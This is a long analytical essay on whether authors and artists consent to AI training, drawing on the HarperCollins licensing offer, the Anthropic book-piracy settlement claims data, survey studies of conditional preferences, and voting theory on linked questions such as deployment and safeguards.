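In late 2024, the publisher HarperCollins asked some authors for permission before letting an AI company train on their books for three years. According to Publishers Weekly, the company would pay $5,000 a book, split equally between the author and HarperCollins, and would use only books whose authors had opted in. The company also agreed to limit word-for-word copying and not to train on pirated books. HarperCollins did not name the company, but Bloomberg reported that it was Microsoft.

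The offer met the two conditions creators ask for most often, so the number of authors who accepted it would be a good test of creators' survey answers. Between 13% and 19% of the Australian authors in Liang and colleagues' survey would have accepted the author's $2,500, which was worth roughly A$3,800 at the time. A much higher acceptance rate at HarperCollins would suggest that many authors who refuse every price in a survey will take a real offer.

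Publishers Weekly reported authors' first reactions while they were still considering the offer. The comedy writer Daniel Kibblesmith, who received the offer for a picture book, called it "abominable". Robert Gottlieb, chairman of the literary agency Trident Media Group, said most of his authors were uneasy, mainly because they did not know who the buyer was. He also doubted that a three-year limit meant much, since nobody can untrain a model. Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, was more positive. She had reservations about the publisher taking half, but pointed out that an author with ten books could earn meaningful money.

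The angry response on social media is a poor guide to how many authors accepted, because those who find an offer insulting have more reason to post about it than those who sign. Refusals would also be hard to interpret. One author might have wanted $10,000, a named buyer or a better split with her publisher, while another might have refused on any terms. Acceptances would be clearer, since an author could decline by doing nothing.

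### The Anthropic settlement

Many more authors had to decide what to do about books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) reports that a judge found in 2025 that training AI on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate sites. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, which authors usually share equally with their publishers.

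The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) reports that rightsholders claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works, or 91.3%. Only 350 validly opted out in time, and their opt-outs covered 1,802 works. This might look like proof that nearly all authors accept AI training if they are paid, even though 79% of the Australian authors said they would refuse any payment. But these were the choices that authors had:

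| Choice | Money from the settlement | Right to sue over the past copying |
|---|---|---|
| File a claim | A share of about $3,000 per book | Given up |
| Do nothing | A share, if another rightsholder claims the book | Given up |
| Opt out | None | Kept |

No choice in the settlement affected whether Anthropic had permission to train on a book. The settlement covers only copying before 25 August 2025, and authors can still sue over the output of Anthropic's models or anything the company does later. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files regardless of how many authors filed claims. An author who opposed all AI training could therefore take the money without contradicting herself, like the writer in the ALCS survey who would accept payment only as compensation for theft.

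The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that it did not use the pirated files to train any model it has released commercially. If that is true, Anthropic paid for downloading and keeping the books, not for building a product with them. Fortune's article, an Associated Press report, however, says that Anthropic used pirated copies to train its chatbot Claude.

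The 91.3% figure is the share of books claimed, not the share of authors who filed, although Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said that "more than 91% of authors and publishers" had claimed their share. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains that a book counts as claimed if any one of its rightsholders files, and that an author who files nothing still gets paid if her publisher does. A publisher with thousands of titles can therefore raise the rate a great deal without any author making a decision.

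The timing of the claims suggests that this happened. On 19 March 2026, 11 days before the deadline, rightsholders had claimed about 55% of the books. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), which gives the figures for that date, comes from the law firms representing the authors and publishers. It adds that the firms still expected claims from "some of the largest class members". Hershberger (2026), in *Nearly All Works Claimed in Anthropic Suit*, gives the final count of claims, and subtracting one from the other shows what happened in between:

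| Period | Claims filed | Books claimed for the first time | New books per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 19 March | 99,450 | 264,809 | 2.7 |
| After 19 March | 20,426 | 175,681 | 8.6 |

The late claims made up about a sixth of the total but covered 40% of the books. Some came from authors who had waited until the last minute, since the Authors Guild was urging its members to file. But few authors have eight or nine eligible books, so publishers' bulk claims probably account for much of the increase.

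Publishers also claimed books by mistake, and those claims aren't evidence of what anyone thinks of AI training. Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about scams and bad deals, reports in *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) that many publishers filed claims on books whose rights had already returned to the authors. One author found 16 such books. Titan Books said it had tried to remove such titles from its bulk claim, and the chief executive of Kensington Publishing blamed a misunderstanding about how to fill in the bulk form.

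The eligible books were also a small part of what Anthropic downloaded. In an April 2026 update, Writer Beware said the pirate libraries contained around seven million works, of which the settlement covers about 7%. The settlement excluded foreign works and works without a US copyright registration.

### Authors who opted out of the settlement

The number of opt-outs is also a poor measure of how many people object to AI training, because opting out preserved the right to sue, and a court can award up to $150,000 for each work. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) estimates that about a third of the writers who opted out have since sued. In one lawsuit, six authors, including the journalist John Carreyrou, argue that class-action settlements resolve claims for "pennies on the dollar". In another, Daniel Gilbert wants to avoid sharing any award with his publisher. These writers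 may also dislike AI training, but they are asking for more money too.

Some authors may not have realized they were leaving the settlement. A law firm called ClaimsHero recruited authors for separate lawsuits by advertising higher payouts, and the court faulted it for not making clear that signing up meant opting out. The firm later had to change its advertising. Other authors may have stayed in because one rightsholder's opt-out removed the book for all its rightsholders, so leaving would have cost a publisher or co-author money too.

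### What silence means under an opt-out

Companies often train on people's data unless those people object, but doing nothing does not necessarily mean agreeing, as the Anthropic settlement shows. The organisers reached 506,194 potential rightsholders by post or email and ran advertisements that appeared more than 100 million times. They received 119,876 claims. Even if each claim came from a different person on the mailing list, about three quarters of the people on it neither claimed nor opted out.

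Some of them were probably not rightsholders, and others may have known that their publisher would file. But few people would turn down a share of $3,000, so most of them cannot have stayed silent because they did not want the money. People who object to training on a social network or a chatbot get no money for filling in the form, so they have even less reason to act.

The share of users who opt out is the product of three numbers:

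opt-out rate = share who object × share of objectors who know about the training × share of those who act

Suppose that 60% of users object. If 40% of them know about the training, which is about the share of Instagram users in noyb's German survey who remembered a notification, and a quarter of those who know fill in the form, then

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 6%

The company could announce that 94% of its users had accepted training, even though most opposed it. From the opt-out rate alone, an outsider could conclude only that at least 6% objected. If she knew that 40% of users were aware of the training, and that objectors were no more aware than others, she could raise the minimum to 15%.

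Silence is equally hard to interpret when people must opt in. If only 10% do so, the other 90% may include many who would have agreed if asked directly. DeviantArt's reversal could therefore change which works were available for training without revealing what most artists wanted.

A company could learn much more by randomly giving some users one default and some the other. Suppose that 6% opt out when the default is to allow training, and 10% opt in when the default is to forbid it. Then about 84% would go along with either default, and the company would know the firm views of only 16%. It could also drop the default and make everyone choose yes or no before continuing. It would then need to vary which answer came first, since the order of the options changed what students chose in the MIT experiment.

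Who consents to AI training also matters to developers. Treiman and colleagues point out that people who consent may differ systematically from those who do not, which would make the data less representative. Something similar may have happened on Unsplash, where professionals held back the most. According to Esade, the researchers estimate that over three years the dataset's release reduced the variety of new pictures by about 4% and increased repetition by 2.5%.

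### How the records compare with stated conditions

Creators tell pollsters that companies should ask before training AI on their work, and many on Unsplash and DeviantArt acted consistently with that view by holding back work, even though they could lose viewers or income. But the right to refuse does not seem to have been enough. DeviantArt let artists refuse and then made refusal the default, but it did not pay them, and they still posted less. This fits the survey of Australian authors, in which only about 5% would allow training without payment.

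The records offer less support for the idea that informing people is enough. In Meta's forum, three quarters of Americans would let chatbots use past conversations if users were informed. On Unsplash, photographers who learned of the dataset seem to have responded by uploading less. The two groups had different things at stake, since a chatbot user may get better answers in return for their data, while a photographer may be helping to train a competitor.

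These cases provide little evidence on whether payment would persuade creators to agree in advance. Unsplash and DeviantArt did not pay for training, and Anthropic paid for copying that had already happened. The acceptance rate at HarperCollins would help, but it would cover only one price. A publisher could learn more by naming the buyer, offering randomly chosen authors different amounts for the same licence, and counting how many sign at each price.

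## What the conditions express

Even if HarperCollins disclosed how many authors accepted its offer, we would not know why the others refused. An author who turned down $2,500 may have wanted more money, believed that no sum gives a company the right to her novel, or doubted that the AI company would keep its promises. If she had once told a pollster that she would allow training "only if they pay", she may have been politely saying no, or the question may have prompted her to think of payment. A stated condition can therefore express a price, a right, distrust or a polite refusal, or it can be an artefact of the question. These explanations lead to different predictions about what people do once the condition is met, so evidence can count against each of them.

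### A price for a loss or risk

Suppose Ana thinks there is a one in ten chance that an image generator trained on her pictures will cost her $2,000 in commissions. Her expected loss is $200, so she accepts any offer above that. If the company also lets her withdraw her pictures later, and she thinks this halves the risk, she accepts anything above $100. The price reading can therefore explain why people ask for control and transparency as well as payment. Control makes the loss less likely, transparency helps her estimate it, and payment compensates her for the expected loss that remains.

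Each photographer has her own minimum. If a company offers *x*, the share who accept is

*A*(*x*) = share of photographers whose minimum is *x* or less

A higher offer can add people to the group who accept but cannot remove anyone, since a person who would take $100 would also take $200. If people have many different minimum prices, acceptance should rise smoothly with the offer.

Some findings fit this well. In Shor's poll, a property tax cut nearly doubled support for local data centres. *Collective Privacy Recovery* (2023) reports an experiment on sharing smartphone data in 64 scenarios that combined different sensors, data collectors and purposes. It describes sharing for rewards as excessive, with a significant loss of privacy. Among Australian authors, however, acceptance stopped rising at about a fifth because the rest refused at any price.

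A Swiss study is harder to reconcile with the price reading. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a summary of their 1997 paper, 50.8% of 305 residents would accept the site without compensation and 24.6% would accept it with compensation. In a second survey, of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4% when compensation was offered. The size of the payment made no difference.

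The arithmetic used for switchers also shows that at least 26% of residents in the first survey were reverse switchers, who would accept the site without payment but not with it. That is about half of those who had been willing. In the second survey, at least 14% were reverse switchers. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attribute this to crowding-out, in which a reward weakens a motive that people already had. Residents who would have accepted the site out of civic duty may refuse when they are offered money.

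The price reading could still explain the fall if the large payment made the site seem more dangerous and so raised the minimum people would accept. But it would then no longer predict that more money never lowers acceptance.

Crowding-out is probably less common with AI. People may feel a duty to accept nuclear waste because their country has to put it somewhere, but few feel a duty to help a company train an image generator. Even when Alizadeh and Gilardi asked X users to give data to university researchers, which some might have done for nothing, payment made them more willing. The Hazle Township residents who compared a developer's $10,000 offer to a bribe reacted more like the Swiss, but nobody knows how many of them would have accepted the data centre without it.

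People also seem to object to some uses of AI for reasons other than risk. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to judge a random selection from 100 uses, such as having a romance with a robot or letting AI decide criminal sentences. Whether people thought a use was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether they thought it reduced accountability, together predicted its average acceptability very accurately. Dishonesty and unnaturalness are hard to see as harms to the person answering. But the paper also cites a German study of 71 scenarios in which risk and benefit alone explained most of the variation, so dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability may add little.

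### A right that payment cannot replace

Ana might believe that her pictures are hers to share, and that a company wrongs her by taking them even if she loses nothing. The company may then owe her money, but paying does not make the taking acceptable. If this is what people mean, their refusals should depend on who wants the work and for what purpose, not on the sum offered. If most people agree once the price is high enough, this reading is wrong.

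Psychologists have studied such refusals as protected values, which people resist trading for anything else, particularly money. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) suggests that these values are rules about actions, not judgments of outcomes. Someone with a protected value for forests tends to think that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. She also thinks she should not take part in the destruction even if it will happen without her. An author with a similar rule about her books would refuse to license one for AI training even if the training went ahead without it.

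In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) call exchanging such a value for money a taboo trade-off. They argue that even considering one can be shameful, because a person who works out what a friendship is worth in dollars is no longer behaving like a friend. In their experiments, people responded to taboo trade-offs with moral outrage and then tried to reaffirm the value. Such outrage would explain why the writer Daniel Kibblesmith called HarperCollins' offer "abominable" instead of asking for more money.

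Protected values are less absolute than they sound. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or removing dying patients' organs without consent. On average, students called 57% of the actions unacceptable however great the benefits. When the interviewer asked them to imagine benefits that would justify these actions, they could do so about half the time but changed only 10% of their absolute answers. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are open to challenge, but the students seem to have found it easier to think of an exception than to give up the rule.

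In a second experiment, 50 people recruited online saw a similar list of actions and could tick reasons that would make them acceptable. They ticked economic benefits in 11% of cases and saving a human life in 30%. So even people who allow exceptions may not allow them for money. In later experiments, people were less absolute when the harm was small or unlikely.

Acceptance also depends on how a trade is described. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as routine or as a tragic necessity. This may help explain why most writers in the ALCS survey would join a collective licence, which resembled schemes they already knew.

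### Contextual integrity and creative workers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is a less absolute version of the rights reading. *Patient Perspectives and Preferences for Consent in the Digital Health Context* summarises its central idea, that the norms of a social context determine whether sharing information is appropriate. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and on what terms it is shared. A patient who describes a rash to her doctor expects the doctor to consult a colleague but not to tell an advertiser.

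Consent and payment belong to the terms, which are only one of the five parts. A company can therefore meet a stated condition and still break the norm by changing the recipient or the purpose. The theory predicts that the same person will give different answers about different data, even when the terms are the same.

Grande, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer Willingness to Share Personal Digital Information for Health-Related Uses*, found that willingness to share among 3,543 US adults depended most on the source and type of data. Respondents considered financial and social media data more sensitive than health records. *Consumer Views on Privacy Protections and Sharing of Personal Digital Health Information* reports that people were also more willing to share when consent came with access to their data, outside oversight and a right to delete it.

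Context also mattered to the 20 artists, designers, writers and programmers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025). The study examined whether "consent, credit and compensation", a common slogan among creative workers, describes what they want. All 20 wanted payment for AI training, though many employees thought their salary was enough while they stayed in the job. Almost all wanted companies to ask for their consent.

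Several distinguished paid work from personal projects. A product designer in France did not mind if a company trained AI on designs he made for his employer, but he would "never" want anyone to profit from "the stuff that I really care about". He does not seem to be asking for a higher fee. Other answers were closer to the price reading. A programmer was fairly comfortable with training because AI tools were still weak, but would be much more reluctant if they began to threaten his job prospects. Kyi and colleagues recommend that companies ask for consent again as the technology advances.

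Credit was the least popular of the three demands. Some workers thought they were not famous enough for it to matter. Others did not want their names attached to whatever a stranger might generate, such as images for a far-right group.

Some employees thought consent was irrelevant because their company owned the work, and one said that programmers could not really refuse. The interviews cannot show how common these views are, because they covered 20 people, mostly in their twenties, who were recruited through personal contacts and a freelancing website.

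A larger survey suggests that many artists want something other than money. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports what roughly 250 artists considered fair compensation for AI training. Only a third chose a flat fee or a share of revenue. Another 27% wanted nobody to profit, or no payment if the use was nonprofit. 20% would donate their work, and 10% rejected every option. A pollster who offered only "pay" and "don't pay" would have missed the artists who objected to profit.

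### Distrust of whoever makes the promise

A person may be willing to accept a practice under a condition but doubt that anyone will meet it. Suppose Ana would license her pictures to a company if it never resold them. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the company will keep a promise not to resell them, and a 90% chance if a regulator can inspect its records and fine it. She therefore agrees only if the regulator has these powers, even though she wants the same safeguard in both cases.

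If people want conditions because they distrust AI companies, a safeguard should raise acceptance more when a trusted outsider enforces it than when the company merely promises it. The difference should be smallest among people who trust the company. If it makes no difference who enforces the safeguard, distrust doesn't explain why people want conditions.

In a Swiss experiment on energy policy, Stadelmann-Steffen and Dermont found that lowering the cost of measures such as environmental taxes could increase support, but promising to compensate voters worked less well. Many voters did not understand how the taxes were supposed to work, or did not believe that they would.

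For AI, the closest test is Bracic and colleagues' experiment on diagnosing a rash, which varied who had vouched for the system. Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made people 11 percentage points more likely to choose a visit, as did certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known medical centre. Certification by the local hospital added 8 points. Unlike the FDA, the Mayo Clinic cannot keep a device off the market, so people seem to have responded more to reputation than to legal power. But no visit came with only the developer's own assurance, so the experiment cannot show whether a promise would have failed to persuade people.

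The same study suggests that patients do not always assume the best of developers when they lack information. Visits were 12 points more popular when patients were told that the training data represented the US population than when they were told nothing about the data. Visits were no less popular when the data came from mostly white, male and wealthy people than when patients were told nothing. Patients who were told nothing may have assumed the data were biased, or may not have thought this bias mattered. In the experiment on AI systems with experiences of their own, by contrast, saying nothing about safeguards worked almost as well as promising them.

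Distrust of technology companies explains part of the demand for government regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who trusted these companies had a weaker preference for government over private regulation, but even they slightly preferred government. *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval* describes a clearer exception to this pattern. People who were more comfortable with an AI tool for detecting diabetic eye disease were more likely to want the FDA to approve it, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps these people were comfortable because they expected someone to check the tool.

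Labels raise the same problem as promises. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews studies in which seals on shopping websites increased trust, and others in which certification, including of AI, had no effect. One proposed explanation is that a label helps a product people do not yet trust but adds nothing once they trust it enough. The label also needs to be credible. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, users' trust in the labels depended on who applied them and how, and mistakes easily damaged that trust.

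### A polite refusal

Few people like to seem hostile to progress, so someone who wants no AI in her hospital may say she would accept it once researchers have proved it perfectly safe, expecting that they never will. A researcher can find such people by asking respondents to suppose the condition has been fully met and counting who still says no.

Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo* reports that 90% of Tetlock's respondents opposed markets for human organs and for adopting babies. Their main objections were that the rich would get the organs and babies, that poverty would force people to sell, and that there might be other solutions. Tetlock then addressed these objections by asking respondents to suppose that the poor received vouchers, everyone had a generous minimum income, and every other method had failed. Under those conditions, 60% were still opposed.

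If nobody moved the other way, the objections given by a third of the opponents did decide their answer. The other two thirds had some further reason. Their stated objections may have been a polite way of refusing, or they may have doubted that any government would provide such an income, in which case the test measured disbelief. A researcher could ask the people who still refuse whether they believe the assurances, and count only those who do believe them.

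The survey of Australian authors comes close to such a test for AI, since most of those who called unpaid training unfair also refused payment. But they were hardly hiding their refusal, because they stated it as soon as they had the chance.

The test does not work for consent, because people can sincerely want to be asked so that they can say no. *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a study of queer and disabled fiction writers, found that participants agreed unanimously that companies should not train AI on copyrighted creative work without consent and compensation. Most would prefer to refuse consent.

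### An artefact of the question

Many respondents have never considered who should get paid when a company trains a chatbot. They may form a view only when a pollster mentions payment, and forget it soon afterwards. If so, their answers should change with the wording or format of the question and have little connection with what they do. A condition is less likely to be an artefact of the survey when people act on it unprompted and give something up to do so.

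*Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) shows how unreliable stated values can be. People often ignore how much of a good they are valuing but respond to irrelevant details, such as what it costs to provide or whether humans or nature damaged it.

The evidence for protected values has the same weakness. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* compared two ways of measuring whether people with protected values disregard quantity. Only one reproduced the earlier finding that they do. Some apparent moral absolutes may therefore result from how researchers ask about them.

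The format of an AI survey can also create or remove a condition, as it did for opt-in data sharing in Zhu's study and probably did when respondents refused any payment for a nearby data centre. But photographers held back pictures from Unsplash without a pollster prompting them.

### The five predictions and the findings

| Reading | Prediction | Findings that fit | Findings that do not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
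| Price | Acceptance rises smoothly with the offer | A tax cut won support for data centres; payment made X users more willing to share data | Compensation reduced support for the Swiss waste site; most Australian authors refused any sum |
| Right | No sum replaces permission, and context matters | Some creative workers would not sell personal projects; about a quarter of artists objected to profit | Most ALCS writers would join a collective licence; X users were about as willing to sell to companies as to researchers |
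| Distrust | A trusted enforcer succeeds where a promise fails | DeviantArt artists posted less even after the site reversed its default; trust in companies weakened the preference for government regulation | Patients valued the FDA and the Mayo Clinic equally; people comfortable with medical AI were keener on FDA approval |
| Polite refusal | People still say no when the condition is met | Most people opposed organ markets after Tetlock answered their objections | People used an algorithm much more once they could adjust its forecasts slightly |
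| Artefact | Answers follow the wording, and behaviour does not follow the answers | Opt-in sharing mattered only in direct comparisons; readers who said they would pay more for human writing did not | Unsplash photographers held back pictures; people gave up money to avoid a data leak of unknown likelihood |

Several findings fit more than one reading. The DeviantArt artists' withdrawal, for example, could also reflect fear of competition, which is a loss under the price reading.

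### Which readings fit payment, transparency and control

Payment means different things for different goods. For posts on X, the simplest explanation is that people wanted a price, since money persuaded many of them and the buyer's identity made little difference. For books and art, concern about rights explains the responses better, since most of the Australian authors refused any payment and many artists wanted a ban on profit instead of a fee.

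Even so, the data cannot rule out that some authors would accept a very high price, since they may have refused in order to protect their future income. Researchers could test this by asking an author to suppose that the model would never compete with her. If she still refused, lost income could not be the reason. The claims in the Anthropic settlement do not help, because filing a claim did not give permission.

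People seem to want transparency mainly because they feel they have a right to know, and partly because it helps them judge risk. In Meta's forum, acceptance of using old conversations without telling people fell after participants had discussed it for a weekend, so the demand for information is unlikely to be only an artefact. Eriksson and colleagues' finding that people object to dishonesty is also consistent with a right to know. But in Erlei and colleagues' experiment, the threat of a leak stopped deterring people when they knew how likely it was, which suggests that they wanted information to weigh the danger. Both motives give people reason to want information about a secret, risky practice, so a survey could separate them by asking whether people would still want to be told if the practice were harmless.

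The idea that people set conditions in return for accepting risk best explains their demand for control over a single decision when that control prevents errors, as an appeal or a doctor's check can. But risk does not explain everything. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people were nearly as satisfied with a little control over an algorithm as with more control.

Distrust plausibly explains some of the demand for control over AI companies, but not all of it, because the heaviest AI users trust these companies more than other people do and still want government involved. They may see regulation as protection against mistakes that even a trustworthy company could make, or think the public has a right to a say. An experiment could describe the same off switch to everyone, telling some people that the company has promised to install it and others that an independent inspector can shut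 the system down. If distrust is the reason people want control, acceptance should differ greatly between the two groups, mostly among people with little faith in AI companies. If people who trust the companies show the same gap, something other than distrust must explain it.

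## Representing and combining conditional preferences

A government or company usually has to make one decision for everyone. To take people's views into account, it needs to record each view in a standard form and then combine the records. The most common form, a yes or a no, cannot represent "Yes, if there are safeguards." If a pollster records that answer as a yes, it counts as support for AI without safeguards, which the respondent rejects. If the pollster records it as a no, it counts as opposition to AI with safeguards, which she accepts.

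Adding a second question about safeguards does not solve the problem, because people with different preferences can give the same two answers. Someone who says yes to both AI and safeguards may prefer no AI to AI without safeguards, or may want AI in any case and regard safeguards as a bonus.

Suppose a country has to decide whether hospitals may use an AI system for diagnosis (deployment, or D) and whether to pay inspectors to check such systems (safeguards, or S). The voters belong to three groups of equal size, which rank the four possible outcomes as follows:

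| Rank | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D with S | D alone | Neither |
| 2 | Neither | D with S | S alone |
| 3 | S alone | Neither | D with S |
| 4 | D alone | S alone | D alone |

Group A wants the AI only if inspectors check it. Group B wants it with or without inspectors, but thinks they are a waste of money. Group C does not want the AI, but would want inspectors if it came. All three groups would rather have neither the AI nor inspectors than have inspectors alone, who would have nothing to inspect. If rejecting the AI means having neither, Group A is made up of switchers, who accept the AI with inspectors and reject it without them, while Group B accepts it either way and Group C rejects it either way.

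### Preferences that depend on another question

A voter's preferences are separable, according to the textbook chapter *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, if her ranking of the possible results on any question or set of questions does not depend on the results of the others. Otherwise they are non-separable. In the example, a voter's view on deployment is separable if

she prefers D with S to S alone *if and only if* she prefers D alone to neither

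The same test applies to safeguards, with D and S swapped. Group B passes both tests because it always wants deployment and never wants safeguards. Group C always opposes deployment, but its view on safeguards depends on whether deployment happens. Group A fails both tests.

Most of the mathematically possible preference rankings are non-separable. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, count 24 ways to rank the four possible outcomes of two yes-or-no questions, and only eight are separable. With three questions, a voter has a fixed view on each one, whatever happens on the others, in 384 of 40,320 possible rankings, or under 1%. Real voters do not choose rankings at random, so these figures are weak evidence of how common such preferences are. But *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses* reports a telephone survey in Franklin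 County, Ohio, which found that much of the public has non-separable preferences on a wide range of issues.

These people have to guess what will happen on one issue when a pollster asks them about the other. A member of Group A who has just answered a question about inspectors may assume that there will be inspectors and say yes to the AI. If the question about the AI comes first, she may say no. In two survey experiments reported in *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (Lacy, 2001), non-separable preferences explained question-order effects, while political knowledge, partisanship and ideology did not. An answer that changes with question order may therefore reflect a stable conditional view and a changed assumption about the condition, rather than an artefact of the survey. For the same reason, a respondent might switch from no to yes after parliament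 passes an inspection law, even though her conditional view has stayed the same.

### Conditional preference networks

Computer scientists have developed a compact way to store such views, called a conditional preference network, or CP-net, which Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) describe in *CP-nets*. Each question is a point in a diagram, and an arrow from one question to another means that the person's preferred answer to the second depends on the result of the first. Each point has a table giving her preferred answer for each combination of results on the questions that affect it. In their simplest example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with fish soup but red with vegetable soup, so an arrow runs from soup to wine.

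Group C's network has the same shape:

deployment → safeguards

The networks for all three groups are:

| Group | Arrows | Deployment? | Safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | In both directions | Yes with safeguards, no without | Yes with deployment, no without |
| B | None | Yes | No |
| C | From deployment to safeguards | No | Yes with deployment, no without |

Each preference holds with everything else equal, and Group C's preferences are enough to determine its whole ranking. Without deployment, the group prefers no safeguards, so neither beats S alone. With safeguards, it prefers no deployment, so S alone beats D with S. With deployment, it prefers safeguards, so D with S beats D alone.

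The other two networks do not rank every pair of outcomes. Group B's network shows that D alone is best and S alone is worst, but each of the remaining outcomes gives the group half of what it wants, and the network does not show which half matters more. Group A's network shows that having D with S or having neither is better than having only one of them, but not which of the two is better. The three networks alone therefore do not show whether most voters prefer D with S to neither. They do, by two groups to one, but if either A or B had the opposite preference, the majority preference would reverse.

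Networks with arrows in both directions, like Group A's, can also be contradictory. For example, someone might want deployment only if there are safeguards, but want safeguards only if there is no deployment. She prefers deployment with safeguards to safeguards alone, safeguards alone to neither, neither to deployment alone, and deployment alone to deployment with safeguards, so her preferences are circular. Boutilier and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in networks without loops, which are the kind they mostly consider. They found it hard to think of sensible loops outside special cases such as web page design, since the questions in a loop must all be equally important.

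Group A's view seems sensible, though. Brams and colleagues describe a voter with the same ranking, who wants longer prison sentences and new prisons together, and would otherwise prefer neither, because the prisons are already overcrowded. Boutilier and colleagues note that merging the questions in a loop removes the loop. Deployment and safeguards would become a single question with four answers, which is enough to record Group A's full ranking. But each further question merged with them at least doubles the number of answers.

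A respondent who doesn't mind whether AI is deployed can cause a subtler problem. Suppose she wants safeguards if it is deployed and none if it isn't. If "doesn't mind" means that deployment makes no difference to her when everything else is equal, then deployment with safeguards is as good as safeguards alone, and deployment alone is as good as neither. But she also prefers deployment with safeguards to deployment alone, and neither to safeguards alone. No ranking satisfies all four statements. She probably means that she is happy with deployment with safeguards or with neither, which is a comparison of combinations and not a view on deployment by itself.

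CP-nets without loops make it easy to find a person's favourite outcome. A program first picks her preferred answers to the questions that depend on no others, then uses those answers to settle the questions that depend on them, and so on. Comparing two other outcomes can be much harder. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that this comparison is NP-hard even without loops, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

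### Voting on each question separately

If the three groups vote on the two questions separately, each in line with its favourite outcome, deployment passes with the votes of A and B, but safeguards fail because only A votes for them. The result is deployment without safeguards, which two thirds of voters rank last.

A majority would have preferred each of the other outcomes to D alone. D with S beats D alone with the votes of A and C, and it beats S alone and the outcome with neither with the votes of A and B. This makes D with S the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in pairwise votes, and D alone the Condorcet loser, the option that loses to every other.

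Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that majority votes on separate questions can produce a Condorcet loser when some voters have non-separable preferences. The result can even be the outcome that every voter ranks last. They give a real example of one such paradox from an internet vote. Linked questions are also common in referendums. Lang and Xia (2016), in *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*, note that two of the 11 propositions Californians voted on in November 2012 were rival plans to raise taxes for education.

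*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) describes a related problem, in which the winning combination of results gets the fewest votes of any combination. Suppose three voters face three proposals, and each votes for a different two of them. Every proposal passes by two votes to one, although nobody voted for all three.

The three-group example is not a strict case of this paradox, which needs at least three yes-or-no questions. D alone is also Group B's favourite, so a third of voters voted for it. The problem in the example is how the other two groups rank D alone, whereas the paradox concerns how many people voted for a combination.

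In an early version of their paper, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker examine a real case, the 28 propositions on California's ballot in November 1990. None of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County voted for the winning side on all 28, which is not surprising given the 268 million possible combinations. The results for three proposals to borrow money for forests, water projects and parks are more informative. The county's voters approved the borrowing for forests and parks but rejected it for water projects, a combination that under 6% had voted for. About 26% had voted for all three and 25% for none.

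### Voting on packages

The most direct remedy is to let people vote on whole outcomes, or packages. In the example, voters need to rank all four packages, because naming only each group's favourite produces a three-way tie between D with S, D alone and neither. With full rankings, D with S wins on pairwise comparisons.

The result still depends on the counting method. The Borda count gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. If each group counts as one voter, "D with S" and "neither" tie on six points. A pairwise comparison depends only on how many people prefer one package to the other, whereas the Borda count also depends on how many packages they rank between the two.

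The main cost is the number of packages, which doubles with every yes-or-no question:

| Questions | Packages | Possible rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 |
| 5 | 32 | a 36-digit number |
| 6 | 64 | a 90-digit number |
| 10 | 1,024 | a 2,640-digit number |

If deployment, payment, transparency, consent and control were each a yes-or-no question, the answers would combine into 32 packages. Brams and colleagues think that ranking more than about eight is probably too much to ask of voters. Asking voters only for their favourite also works poorly when there are many packages. In *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*, Endriss (2024) calculates that if 20 people choose at random among 1,024 packages, there is about an 83% chance that no package gets more than one vote.

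Organisers can shorten the list in advance, but Endriss warns that this gives whoever chooses the packages a great deal of power, like that of a sponsor who chooses the proposals for a deliberative poll.

### Voting in sequence

People can instead vote on one question, learn the result, and then vote on the other. Whether this helps the three groups depends on the order and on whether they think ahead:

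| Order | How people vote at first | First result | Second result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, then S | For their favourite outcome | D passes | S passes | D with S |
| D, then S | Looking ahead | D passes | S passes | D with S |
| S, then D | For their favourite outcome | S fails | D fails | Neither |
| S, then D | Looking ahead | S passes | D passes | D with S |

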